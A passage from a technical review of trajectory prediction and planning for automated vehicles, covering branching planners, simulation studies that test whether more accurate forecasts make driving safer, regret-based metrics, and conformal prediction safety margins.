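If the predictor outputs half the true standard deviation, the calculated distance between the modes becomes four times as large. The modes then seem to separate sooner than they do, so the planner sets the branching time too early and delays braking as if the other driver's manoeuvre will soon be clear. This can happen even if every mode is present and has the right probability. The check on the latest feasible time limits the effect of this error, because it depends on the room available to the ego vehicle and not on how soon the modes separate.

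RACP argues that continuous belief updates make an exact branching time less important. At the T-junction, a fixed time of 2.4 seconds gave nearly the same progress as an ideal time calculated from the drivers' true intentions (91.3 metres against 91.7). Two methods of estimating the branching time during the drive did slightly worse. This is compatible with the gain that Bouzidi and colleagues found, since they compared their estimate with branching after the first step, not with a well-chosen fixed time. With branching times of 2 seconds or less, RACP couldn't always find a plan within its risk limit.

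The planner also needs a rule for when one manoeuvre is certain enough to drop the branches for the others. Zheng and colleagues give the example of treating a cut-in as certain once its probability exceeds 95%, but note that this works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. If the predictor is overconfident, the probability passes 95% too early and the planner drops a branch it may still need. The collision constraints protect the vehicle from errors in the mode probabilities only until the planner drops that branch.

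### Too many combinations

As in joint forecasting, the number of combinations multiplies with every car, so a tree with a branch for each combination soon becomes too large to compute. *Parallel Branch Model Predictive Control on GPUs* (2025) notes that the tree also grows with every added branching point, and it saves time by computing many parts of the tree in parallel on a graphics processor. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) makes the tree smaller by branching only in the first few steps and then extending each branch without further splits. With three possible reactions per step, branching at all of 20 steps gives about 3.5 billion final branches, while branching at only the first two gives nine. However, the smaller tree can't account for drivers who change their minds after the branching stops.

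The reachability-based planner uses driving corridors to keep the number of constraints from growing with the number of cars. In the 2024 planner, each car added its own collision constraints to every branch. With 12 cars, two branches and 40 time steps, this comes to 3,040 constraints, including the road boundaries. The corridors cover all the cars together with 320 constraints, however many cars there are. RACP considers every combination of the cars' modes, which was manageable in its tests because each car had only two or three. Its average computing time rose from 135 milliseconds with one other car to 204 milliseconds with three.

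Corridors reduce the computation each branch needs, but the planner still has to select which combinations of modes to cover. The reachability-based planner appears to group the modes by number, with one corridor covering the first mode of every car, another the second, and so on. If car A follows its first mode and car B its second, the corridors may not cover that combination, even though the predictor forecast both movements correctly.

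## Simulation experiments: do better forecasts make safer driving?

Benchmarks rank predictors by how closely their forecasts match recorded driving. The ranking matters for safety only if a vehicle with more accurate forecasts also drives more safely. Researchers can test this by pairing each of several predictors with the same planner and simulating the driving. In two such experiments, from 2023 and 2025, benchmark accuracy was a poor guide to how well the vehicle drove, for partly different reasons.

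### Eight predictors in dense traffic

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) selected ten predictors: four simple methods, such as assuming that every road user keeps its current velocity, and six neural networks. The training data came from about 60,000 scenes in SUMMIT, a simulator of crowded traffic on real street maps. The driving tests also used SUMMIT, so road users behaved much as they had in the training data. Two of the neural networks were too slow to use for driving, which left eight predictors.

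For each predictor, the ego vehicle drove 50 scenes along a 50-metre route, among simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians that responded to it. The two planners, RVO and DESPOT, controlled only the vehicle's speed. RVO treats the forecast paths as certain and avoids them. DESPOT plans using probabilities for what other drivers intend.

The researchers averaged safety, comfort and speed into one driving score. DESPOT rarely caused a collision, so they measured safety as the share of time steps in which another road user was within 1 metre of the ego vehicle. A car waiting 80 centimetres behind a cyclist at a red light therefore counts as unsafe. Faster driving can also offset close approaches in a predictor's score, so the score isn't a collision rate.

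Accuracy on recorded scenes, measured by the average distance between the true path and the forecast path (ADE), had no significant relation to this score. With DESPOT, predictors with larger errors even tended to produce better driving, though eight predictors are too few to rule out chance. Accuracy matched driving performance more closely when only the best of six forecast paths was counted (minADE), but the relation was still not significant with RVO, and with DESPOT larger errors still tended to go with better driving.

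### The dynamics gap

In a recording, the ego vehicle's path is fixed, whatever the predictor forecasts. On the road, the forecast affects what the ego vehicle does, and other drivers respond to that. Suppose that in a recording the human driver slowed down and a car merged in front. A forecast that the car would wait is wrong on the dataset. But an ego vehicle that relied on this forecast would keep its speed, and the other car might then wait. Tran and colleagues call this difference between the recorded and the resulting traffic the *dynamics gap*.

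When they measured forecast errors during the simulated drives, larger errors correlated with worse driving under both planners. They calculated that the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch between dataset accuracy and driving performance with RVO, and 70.3% with DESPOT.

These percentages measure how far the correlation between prediction error and driving score moves toward −1, the value it would have if accuracy completely determined driving. The published figures imply that RVO's correlation goes from about 0 on the dataset to −0.77 in the simulator, which is 77% of the way. DESPOT's goes from about +0.65 to −0.51, which is 1.16 out of a possible 1.65, or 70%. With one data point per predictor, a correlation of −0.51 could easily be chance.

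The percentages aren't shares of a whole either. By the same method, using the best of several paths accounts for another 70% with RVO. The errors and the driving scores also come from the same drives. Erratic driving may make other road users harder to predict, so the driving may cause some of the forecast errors. The measurement has limited practical use, because anyone who has run the simulation can score the driving directly.

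### When a forecast takes too long

Computing time also mattered, because DESPOT calls the predictor repeatedly while it compares possible futures, so a slow predictor leaves time for fewer comparisons. Tran and colleagues ran the simulator in real time, then slowed it down to give the planner 10 and 30 times as long for each step.

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Score in real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
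|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM, a small neural network | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT, a larger neural network | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Most similar past path | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, each step lasts about 0.03 seconds, which is enough for one HiVT forecast. With more time, the small network did better than constant velocity, but no learned predictor did better than constant acceleration. This result may not apply to planners that need only one forecast per step.

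### Learned and perfect forecasts in 50 interactive scenes

Bouzidi and colleagues ran the 2025 experiment on nuPlan, a simulator that starts each scene from a real recording. Most recorded driving involves little interaction, so they selected 50 scenes, each 15 seconds long, in which the ego vehicle's path met another road user's and the two were due at the meeting point within three seconds of each other. The scenes included merges, lane changes, junctions and pedestrian crossings.

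The experiments compared three learned predictors, MTR, Wayformer and Autobot, and a smaller "Mini" version of each. They also included a kinematic predictor, which extended each road user's current motion, and an "oracle", which supplied perfect forecasts by reading road users' future motion from the recording. Each predictor was tested with two planners. One used only the most probable path of each road user, and the other was the reachability-based branching planner. The errors in the table are minADE values measured during the simulated drives, and the collision rates count only collisions for which the ego vehicle was at fault.

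| Forecasts | Error | Collisions, single-path planner | Collisions, branching planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 m | 12% | 2% |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 16% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 14% | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 m | 10% | 4% |
| Autobot | 1.07 m | 14% | 8% |
| Autobot-Mini | 1.18 m | 14% | 4% |
| Kinematic | 1.52 m (six guesses) or 2.93 m (one) | 18% | 4% |

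With 50 scenes, each collision changes the collision rate by 2 percentage points, so most differences between predictors amount to one or two collisions. The largest difference between a model and its smaller version occurred with the branching planner, where MTR had four collisions and MTR-Mini had one. Even if MTR-Mini avoided three of those four collisions and caused no new ones, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in four. A single collision in 50 scenes is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 11%.

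The difference between the planners is more convincing. The branching planner had fewer collisions with every predictor, and over all eight rows it had 19 collisions in 400 runs, compared with 55 for the single-path planner. The rows aren't independent, because they reuse the same 50 scenes. The branching planner drove more slowly, averaging 7.9 to 8.6 m/s against 8.9 to 9.6 m/s, but it still got a higher nuPlan score with every predictor, and that score also rewards progress and comfort.

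It is less clear that branching caused the improvement. A perfect forecast contains only one future, so the branching planner has nothing to branch over. Yet with perfect forecasts it still had fewer collisions than the single-path planner, one compared with six. Something else must explain that difference, perhaps the driving corridors or the lower speed, and it probably helped with the other predictors too.

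The single-path planner still had six collisions with perfect forecasts, which also limits how much a better predictor could help it. Bouzidi and colleagues don't explain the collisions individually. The planner may have failed to find a safe path in time. The simulation may also have contributed, because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. If a recorded driver moved into a gap that the original human-driven car had left open, the replayed car makes the same move even when the planner's car is in the gap.

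Replay makes the comparison fair, since every predictor is tested in the same traffic. It also removes half of the dynamics gap, because the forecasts affect how the ego vehicle drives but other vehicles don't react to it. The experiment therefore can't test how well a predictor handles a driver who might yield.

### Forecasts that jump from one moment to the next

Benchmarks ask for a single forecast per scene, whereas a vehicle needs a new one several times a second. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore measured *temporal consistency*, meaning how much successive forecasts agree about the same future moment:

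change = |position forecast now − position forecast one step later for the same moment| / current speed.

Suppose a predictor gives another car a 51% chance of going straight and a 49% chance of turning, and a tenth of a second later gives 49% and 51%. The probabilities have hardly changed, but the most probable path has switched from going straight to turning. A planner that uses only the most probable path may make the automated vehicle speed up, brake and speed up again. A branching planner plans for both paths throughout, so the switch matters less.

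The Autobot models had the least consistent forecasts, with average changes of 5.5 and 6.1, compared with 2.6 to 3.2 for the other learned predictors. They also had the lowest nuPlan scores with the single-path planner, at 0.58 and 0.59 out of 1, while the others scored between 0.65 and 0.70. This fits the explanation, but the two Autobot models are closely related and differ from the others in more than consistency. The kinematic predictor had the most consistent forecasts of any imperfect predictor, but it had the most collisions with the single-path planner.

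Tran and colleagues found only a weak relation between temporal consistency and driving performance. Their planners may explain the discrepancy. RVO makes the decision at each step without reference to the previous one, and DESPOT samples many futures, so neither has to revise an earlier path when the forecast changes suddenly.

### Unfamiliar data and smaller models

Before the simulated drives, Bouzidi and colleagues trained the learned predictors on four driving datasets and tested them on those and on nuPlan, which they had kept out of the training. These are the minADE values for two of the predictors and their smaller versions:

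| Predictor | Parameters | Familiar datasets | nuPlan | 50 interactive scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 65.2 million | 0.60 m | 0.64 m | 0.94 m |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 million | 0.64 m | 0.64 m | 0.98 m |
| Wayformer | 15.2 million | 0.50 m | 0.57 m | 0.87 m |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 million | 0.53 m | 0.57 m | 0.88 m |

Changing the dataset reduced accuracy only slightly, but the learned predictors' errors were about 50% larger in the interactive scenes. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute this increase mainly to the difficulty of those scenes, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the kinematic predictor's error with six guesses fell from 1.85 metres on nuPlan to 1.52 metres in the interactive scenes. The learned predictors may have been trained on too few interactions of this kind, or the simulated ego vehicle may have driven in ways that human drivers in the training data did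 not.

The larger models were more accurate on familiar data, but this advantage disappeared on nuPlan. Bouzidi and colleagues suspect that the larger models had *overfitted*, meaning they had learned patterns in the training data that don't hold elsewhere. This would help explain why the smaller models drove as well as the larger ones. Across all three families and both planners, the smaller models had 25 collisions in 300 runs and the larger ones had 31. This is good evidence that the smaller models were not much worse, but not that they were safer.

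Whether MTR or Wayformer had the higher driving score also depended on the planner. Wayformer had the smaller forecast error throughout. It scored slightly higher than MTR with the branching planner, 0.84 against 0.82, but lower with the single-path planner, 0.65 against 0.70.

### Larger tests, and planners that misuse good forecasts

Fifty scenes is a small sample, but larger tests have produced similar results. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) compared forecast accuracy with driving performance in 9,059 scenes from nuScenes, using one planner and three learned predictors. For each predictor, scenes with more accurate forecasts tended to have lower driving scores, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.40. This is likely because slow traffic is easy to forecast but allows little progress, which counts toward the driving score. Forecast accuracy had almost no correlation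 with collisions alone.

One proposed alternative score rewards accuracy in simple scenes and a wide spread of forecasts in critical ones. It correlated with driving performance in the right direction, but weakly, at 0.18 to 0.27. A predictor can also raise its score in critical scenes by adding forecasts of actions that no driver would choose.

*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) tested several planners with their usual forecasts, with perfect forecasts and with none. The tests used 1,118 ordinary nuPlan scenes and 80 unusual ones involving jaywalkers, parked vehicles in the way and lane changes in dense traffic. In the reactive tests, the other vehicles followed the Intelligent Driver Model, so they braked for the planner's vehicle, and a perfect forecast matched this response.

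| Planner and test | Usual forecasts | Perfect forecasts | No forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, replayed traffic | 92.8 | 93.8 | 41.1 |
| DTPP, reactive traffic | 68.2 | 64.0 | 54.8 |
| DIPP, reactive traffic | 77.7 | 79.0 | 56.9 |
| DIPP, reactive traffic, unusual scenes | 21.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |

Planners need some forecast, but a perfect one improved them little and sometimes made them worse. The planner PDM-Closed, which usually assumes that every other vehicle keeps its velocity, gained only one point on a scale of 0 to 100 when it was given perfect knowledge of the future.

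The planners may have adapted to their own predictors. For example, in *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (2022), Huang, Liu and colleagues trained DIPP by using errors in the ego vehicle's plan to adjust both the predictor and the weights of the planner's penalties. They found that this led to better driving than training the predictor separately. But weights that suit one predictor's typical errors may not suit a forecast without errors.

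Distelzweig and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the planners consider too few manoeuvres. PDM-Closed compares 15 candidate plans, all roughly along the current lane, so even a perfect forecast of a gap in the next lane doesn't help it. When the researchers raised the number of candidates to 60 and included lane changes, the score on the unusual scenes rose from about 42 to 64. With 60 candidates but no lane changes, the score was only 43.

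Waymo's scaling study, described earlier, seems to contradict these results, because its models failed less often in simulation as their forecasts improved. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for driving, and note that studies which found otherwise had compared different kinds of model. Both findings can be true, because a large gain in accuracy within one family of models usually comes with better modelling of traffic in general, while a difference of a few centimetres in minADE between families can easily matter less than speed, consistency or fit with the planner. With the branching planner, for instance, Bouzidi and colleagues saw little loss of driving quality until minADE exceeded about 1.3 metres.

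*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) suggests that calibration is a better guide to planning success than distance error. In planning tests on recorded scenes, success rates rose when the predictors' stated confidence closely matched the outcomes, but routes were somewhat longer. Modest improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference. The datasets record pedestrians, so the result may not hold for cars.

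### Tests with traffic that reacts

To measure how much replayed traffic distorts such tests, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, rebuilt real driving scenes in a simulator and had four end-to-end models drive through them with either replayed or reactive traffic. In the reactive version, each car follows its recorded path until something blocks it, and then brakes. The researchers report that replay inflates the collision rate but under-counts collisions that the ego vehicle causes, although the second difference wasn't statistically significant. The simulator also adds cars to keep at least five moving near the ego vehicle, so denser traffic may explain part of the result.

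Reactive traffic can also give misleading results, because the model that controls the simulated drivers may be wrong. For example, a model that only brakes for obstacles can't represent a driver who speeds up to close a gap. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes a system that trains with reactive traffic but tests with replay, because a good result in reactive traffic could come from unrealistically helpful neighbours rather than the ego vehicle's driving. Testing with both, as Distelzweig and colleagues did, at least shows which conclusions depend on the kind of traffic.

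End-to-end models allow another kind of test, in which researchers change the forecast inside the model. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained simple readouts, called probes, to extract a model's forecasts about other vehicles from its internal activity. Replacing wrong forecasts with correct ones often improved the model's plan. In near-collisions, the models had started to take account of the critical vehicle too late. This test gives more direct evidence than a comparison of two predictors that better forecasts can help, because the rest of the model stays the same.

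### Measures that count only errors that matter to the plan

A predictor may be badly wrong about a car that the ego vehicle will never meet. *Planning-aware* measures therefore give more weight to errors about road users who affect the plan. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, first learn from human driving how strongly drivers avoid closeness to others, leaving their lane and harsh control movements. They combine these into a penalty for the ego vehicle, then calculate how much the penalty changes when another road user's forecast position shifts slightly. This *sensitivity* determines the weight:

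weighted error = average over road users of (weight × forecast error).

In one example, another vehicle approaches the automated vehicle head-on. Two forecasts are equally far from the truth, but one moves the oncoming vehicle into the automated vehicle's path and has a sensitivity of 0.90, while the other moves it away and has a sensitivity of 0.21. The true path has a sensitivity of 0.57. An error gets extra weight only when the forecast's sensitivity exceeds that of the true path, so the first error has a weight of 1.33 (1 + 0.90 − 0.57) and the second has a weight of 1.

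This weighting rule gives extra weight to false alarms rather than missed dangers. A forecast that wrongly puts the other vehicle in the way would cause unnecessary caution, whereas one that wrongly moves it out of the way could hide a real danger. A developer who cares most about missed dangers would need a different rule.

*Control-aware* measures work similarly. Tran and colleagues describe one, CAPO, that gives more weight to road users who provoke a larger reaction from the ego vehicle. They object that both kinds of measure still use recorded driving and so do not close the dynamics gap.

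In *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, Wang (2026) found that most changes to a forecast didn't alter the plan. Wang took a joint predictor, in which each mode pairs a future for the ego vehicle with a future for the surrounding traffic, and recombined the pairs. For example, "ego vehicle goes, cross traffic yields" might become "ego vehicle goes, cross traffic goes". Each road user's own forecast stayed the same, so measures such as minADE couldn't detect the change. Across 1,400 scenes, the change affected how the planner scored the candidate plans relative to one another in 87.9% of cases, but it altered the chosen plan in only 8.1%. When the planner was set to depend less on the pairing, the chosen plan changed in 3.0%. It wasn't clear whether the new choices were better or worse, and no vehicle acted on them.

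### Regret

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, measure the harm to the plan directly. After a drive, they take what the other road users really did and compare the plan that the vehicle carried out with the best one available:

regret = reward of the best plan in hindsight − reward of the plan carried out.

Two cases show how this differs from distance. Both use the penalties from the motorway example as negative rewards, −1 for braking and −50 for a collision. In the first, the predictor expects a car on the far side of a junction to turn, but the car goes straight on. In the second, the predictor expects a car in the next lane to stay there, but the car drifts into the ego vehicle's lane.

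| | Car across the junction | Car in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error | 10 m | 1 m |
| Plan carried out | carry on | carry on |
| Best plan in hindsight | carry on | brake |
| Regret | 0 | 49 |

By distance, the harmless error is ten times as bad as the one that causes a collision.

Nakamura and colleagues found that such rewards are hard to compare between scenes. In one of their simulations, the ego vehicle expected a stopped truck to move off, began a lane change and collided. In another, it swerved sharply at a junction to avoid traffic. The regrets were almost equal, at 11.4 and 11.7. They therefore convert rewards into probabilities:

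P(plan) = exp(reward of the plan) / Σ exp(reward of each possible plan),

and define regret as the difference between the probabilities of the best plan and the plan carried out. On this scale, the collision has a regret of 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

The conversion also compresses large differences. In the motorway example, the collision has a regret of almost 1 and needless braking has a regret of 0.46, so the collision counts about twice as much as the braking instead of 49 times as much. The measure can also understate a crash that was easy to avoid. If ten plans would have avoided the collision equally well, each has a probability of at most 10%, so the regret can't exceed 0.1.

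Judging in hindsight also penalizes a vehicle that chose well but was unlucky, as Cruise's robotaxi may have been on Geary Boulevard. The calculation assumes that other drivers would have acted the same way whatever the ego vehicle did.

From 96 simulated drives of 20 seconds each, Nakamura and colleagues listed the 20 scenes with the highest regret and the 20 with the largest forecast errors. Only 35% of the scenes were on both lists. In one scene with a large error but little regret, the predictor kept forecasting that a faraway car would change lanes.

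They then held back 20 scenes for testing and retrained part of the predictor on different subsets of the remaining scenes. The figures are the average collision costs in the high-regret test scenes.

| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 |
| 20 at random | 7.2 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 |
| All 76 | 1.2 |

The planner was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the forecasts. Twenty well-chosen scenes helped more than twenty random ones, but the collision cost was still about three times as high as with the full set. More accurate forecasts coincided with better driving in the high-regret scenes but not in the low-regret ones. The high-regret test set contained only three scenes, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

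## Conformal prediction: safety margins from past forecast errors

Even an accurate predictor makes errors, so the planner needs an estimate of how large the next one might be. A bell curve around the forecast gives a reliable estimate only if the predictor has calculated the curve's width correctly. Conformal prediction instead measures how far off past forecasts were, then puts a margin around each new forecast wide enough to have covered most of those errors.

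### From past errors to a margin

The usual version, *split* conformal prediction, needs a finished predictor and a set of recorded drives that the developers kept out of its training. For a forecast one second ahead, the steps are:

1. Run the predictor on each held-out drive and measure the distance between the forecast position and the true one.
2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a failure probability δ and take the error at rank p = (n + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up, where n is the number of drives.
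4. Use that error as the margin, so that the ego vehicle keeps its normal safe distance plus the margin from every new forecast position.

With 999 past errors and a failure probability of 5%, p is 950. If the 950th smallest error is 1.4 metres and the planner normally keeps 2 metres away from other cars, it now keeps 3.4 metres away from where it expects them to be.

If the new drive comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the margin. This requires only *exchangeability*, which means that swapping the new drive with any of the old ones wouldn't change the statistics. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the predictor doesn't have to be good, since a poor one just gets a wide margin.

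In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues built these margins into a planner that uses model predictive control. They proved that if the planner finds a path that respects the margins for the whole trip, the trip is safe with at least the chosen probability. They demonstrated the planner in CARLA, a driving simulator, at a junction full of pedestrians.

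Very small failure probabilities require a lot of data. At 0.02%, the stricter braking threshold in the motorway example, the formula gives a finite margin only if there are at least 4,999 held-out drives. With exactly 4,999, the margin is the largest error among them.

### One margin for a whole forecast

A planner has to avoid the other car at every moment of the forecast. A three-second forecast at ten steps a second has 30 time steps, and a 95% margin at each step doesn't give 95% safety over all of them. The failure probabilities can add up, as Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*. After 20 steps at 5% each, the upper bound on the chance of at least one failure reaches 100%, so there is no longer any guarantee for the forecast as a whole.

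Lindemann and colleagues divide the 5% among the steps. With 30 steps, each gets 0.17%, and p rises from 950 to 999, so the margin at every step is the largest error in the whole set. Beyond 50 steps, 999 drives are too few for any finite margin. The division also tends to make the margins larger than necessary, because it allows for the worst case, in which errors at different steps never occur in the same drive. In practice, a forecast that is badly wrong after 2 seconds is usually still wrong after 2.1 seconds.

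The alternative is to give each drive a single score. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) divides each error by the typical error for that time step and keeps the largest ratio from each drive. Suppose the typical error is 0.2 metres after one second and 1.2 metres after three, and the 950th smallest ratio is 2.5. The margins are then 0.5 metres and 3 metres, and there is a 95% probability that the errors at all 30 steps stay within their margins. *JEPA-Shield* applies this method to the path of a vehicle parking itself, but the calculation is the same for forecasts of other cars.

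### What the 95% refers to

The guarantee is an average over comparable situations. Suppose 90% of drives are simple car-following, where the margin covers the true path 99% of the time, and 10% are busy junctions, where it covers the true path only 59% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%, so a 95% guarantee holds even though the true path falls outside the margin in 41% of junction forecasts. In those cases the planner has no guarantee against a collision, though one may not occur.

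The 95% is also an average over the sets of held-out drives a developer might have collected. Any one set may, by chance, contain too few drives with large forecast errors, and the real coverage can then be below 95%. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives a formula for how large this shortfall could be. With 999 drives, a developer can be 99% confident that the real coverage is at least about 93%.

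Kim and colleagues note that their guarantee doesn't hold for all candidate plans at once. This matters when a planner compares many plans and the forecast depends on the plan, as in ego-conditioned prediction. The planner then tends to pick a plan with an optimistic forecast, so the errors for that plan are untypical of the past errors used to set the safety margin.

### When other drivers respond to the margins

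Lindemann and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle's movements don't change how others behave, which they consider roughly true for a car that drives conservatively. But adding margins changes how the ego vehicle drives. It may stop earlier or leave a wider gap, and the drivers around it respond. The held-out errors come from traffic around a car using the old planner, so they no longer represent the traffic around a car using the new one.

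Binny and Dixit handle this by repeating the calibration. They first let the planner drive without margins, record the forecast errors and compute margins from them. Then they let it drive with those margins and recompute them from the new errors, repeating this until the margins stop changing. To avoid large jumps, they move each margin only 80% or 90% of the way to its newly computed value in each round.

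Whether the process settles depends on how strongly the traffic reacts. If widening the margin by 10 centimetres changes the other vehicles' behaviour so that the next calibration adds another 5, later calibrations add 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the margin settles. If the next calibration adds another 12 centimetres instead, the margin may never settle. The proof also requires behaviour to change smoothly with the margin, which is doubtful where a slightly wider margin makes the ego vehicle go second instead of first.

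The researchers simulated small vehicles that started around a circle and had to cross it without hitting each other. In the two-vehicle test, only the ego vehicle used margins, and up to 15% of forecasts could fall outside them. In the three-vehicle test, all the vehicles used margins, and up to 10% of forecasts could fall outside. A run counted as completed if the ego vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

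| Margins | Two vehicles: collisions | Completed | Outside margin | Three vehicles: collisions | Completed | Outside margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 57.0% | – | 35.2% | 24.5% | – |
| Calibrated once | 0% | 90.5% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 88.5% | 40.4% |
| Calibrated repeatedly | 0.5% | 96.5% | 12.4% | 1.0% | 87.5% | 11.0% |
| Calibrated repeatedly, predictor retrained | 1.5% | 97.0% | 4.1% | 0% | 97.0% | 7.1% |

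The margins that Binny and Dixit calibrated only once were far too wide with two vehicles and far too narrow with three. With two, almost no forecasts fell outside the margins, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other until time ran out. With three, 40% fell outside, four times the limit. An engineer therefore can't account for other drivers' reactions by always adding a little extra margin, because the margins may already be too wide.

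Repeated calibration came much closer to meeting the limits but did not fully meet them. With three vehicles and no retraining, 11.0% of forecasts fell outside the margins. The real shortfall is probably larger, because the method is meant to limit the share of *interactions* with at least one forecast outside the margin, which is usually higher than the share of individual forecasts. When Binny and Dixit ran that version for more rounds, the margins began to change again, so they had not settled at a stable point. The simulated vehicles also all planned in much the same way, unlike real drivers.

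The guarantee applies only once the margins have settled. Before that, the vehicle has to drive with margins that may be wrong, starting with none at all. This is acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, propose a method that is meant to be safe in every round. It starts with a margin so wide that it should hold whatever the car does, for example 2 metres around a pedestrian's forecast path. After each round it computes a narrower margin from the new data and adds an allowance for the effect of the next change of plan:

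next margin = margin from new data + β × change in the car's plan.

The factor β is the largest shift in the pedestrian's path that a given change in the car's controls can cause. If the new data support a margin of 1.2 metres and the new plan could shift the pedestrian's path by at most 0.3 metres, the next margin is 1.5 metres.

The method also allows for chance. With 999 runs in a round and 99% confidence, it uses the 998th smallest error, where ordinary split conformal prediction uses the 950th. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested it in simulations of a car with a pedestrian and of a quadcopter. The weak point is β, which nobody has measured for real road users and which may not have a useful value. A pedestrian at the kerb either waits or steps out, and a small difference in the car's speed can change that decision and shift the pedestrian's path by several metres.

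Interaction is only one reason past errors can stop being representative. *When Environments Shift* (2026) also lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms.

### Margins that adapt over time or by type of scene

An *adaptive* margin responds to such changes while the vehicle drives. A common rule adjusts the failure probability used to compute the margin after each forecast:

new failure probability = old one + step × (target − miss),

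where "miss" is 1 if the last forecast fell outside its margin and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.01, one miss lowers the failure probability from 5% to 4.05%, which widens the margin. Each forecast inside the margin then raises it by 0.05 points, so it takes 19 good forecasts to undo one miss. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) brought this approach to motion planning. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the resulting margins in a POMDP planner to build a *shield*, which blocks actions that would bring the vehicle too close to someone.

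The rule works without exchangeability, but it guarantees only that the share of misses approaches 5% over a long period. Twenty misses in a row at one junction followed by 380 good forecasts on an empty road would satisfy that guarantee. The rule also widens the margin only after a forecast has failed.

Calibrating a separate margin for each type of scene addresses the junction problem more directly. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for junctions, merges, roundabouts and other scenes in the nuPlan dataset. In the example above, junctions would get a margin wide enough for 95% coverage, and car-following would get a narrower one. The guarantee still holds only on average within each type of scene.

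Dividing the data by type of scene leaves fewer drives for calculating each margin. If 999 drives cover ten types of scene, each type has about 100, which is enough for a 95% margin at a single time step but too few if the 5% allowance for error must be divided among 30 steps. Shu and colleagues reduce this problem by modelling how errors at different time steps are related. They also look for the point at which each forecast becomes unreliable, so that a planner could rely on the forecast up to that point and treat the rest with caution.

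Separate margins along and across the lane suit vehicles better than a circular margin. Forecasts are often wrong about how far a car will travel but seldom about which lane it will be in. A circle large enough to cover a 4-metre error along the road would also block the next lane, even if the car never strays more than half a metre sideways.

### Margins around several possible futures

A forecast with several modes has no single position to measure the error from, so the error is usually measured from the closest mode, as in minADE. The planner then has to stay outside the margin around every mode, however unlikely, which makes it as cautious as a planner with one path for all modes. If it drops unlikely modes to save time, the guarantee no longer applies.

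Shu and colleagues choose the closest mode separately for each direction, so their score can understate the error. At the junction from the section on Waymo's predictors, path A ends 30 metres ahead, and path B ends 14 metres ahead and 10 to the right. If a car brakes in its own lane and ends 16 metres ahead, its error along the road is only 2 metres, measured from B, and its sideways error is zero, measured from A. The score is therefore small, although the car is about 10 metres from the nearest forecast position. Margins based on such scores can leave this car outside both regions.

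Even with a better score, conformal prediction doesn't make up for a missing mode. Suppose 3% of the cars in a right-turn lane go straight and the predictor has no mode for that. Their errors are huge but all fall within the worst 5%, so they hardly affect a 95% margin. The guarantee would hold, but the margin would not protect a robotaxi turning across that lane from a car like the Prius in San Francisco.

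### How well stated risks match observed ones

Many planners calculate a collision probability from the forecast and compare it with a limit. That works only if the probabilities are roughly right, which has rarely been tested.

*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* uses recordings of pedestrians to test whether the forecasts have the right spread. If a two-dimensional bell curve is correct, 39% of true positions lie within one standard deviation of the forecast, 86% within two and 99% within three. For a predictor called Social-LSTM, trained with the standard objective, the averages were about 54%, 78% and 89%. The forecasts were too wide near the centre and too narrow further out, so no single correction factor would fix them. About 11% of true positions fell beyond three standard deviations, instead of the 1% expected, and these rare movements are the ones a planner most needs to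 allow for.

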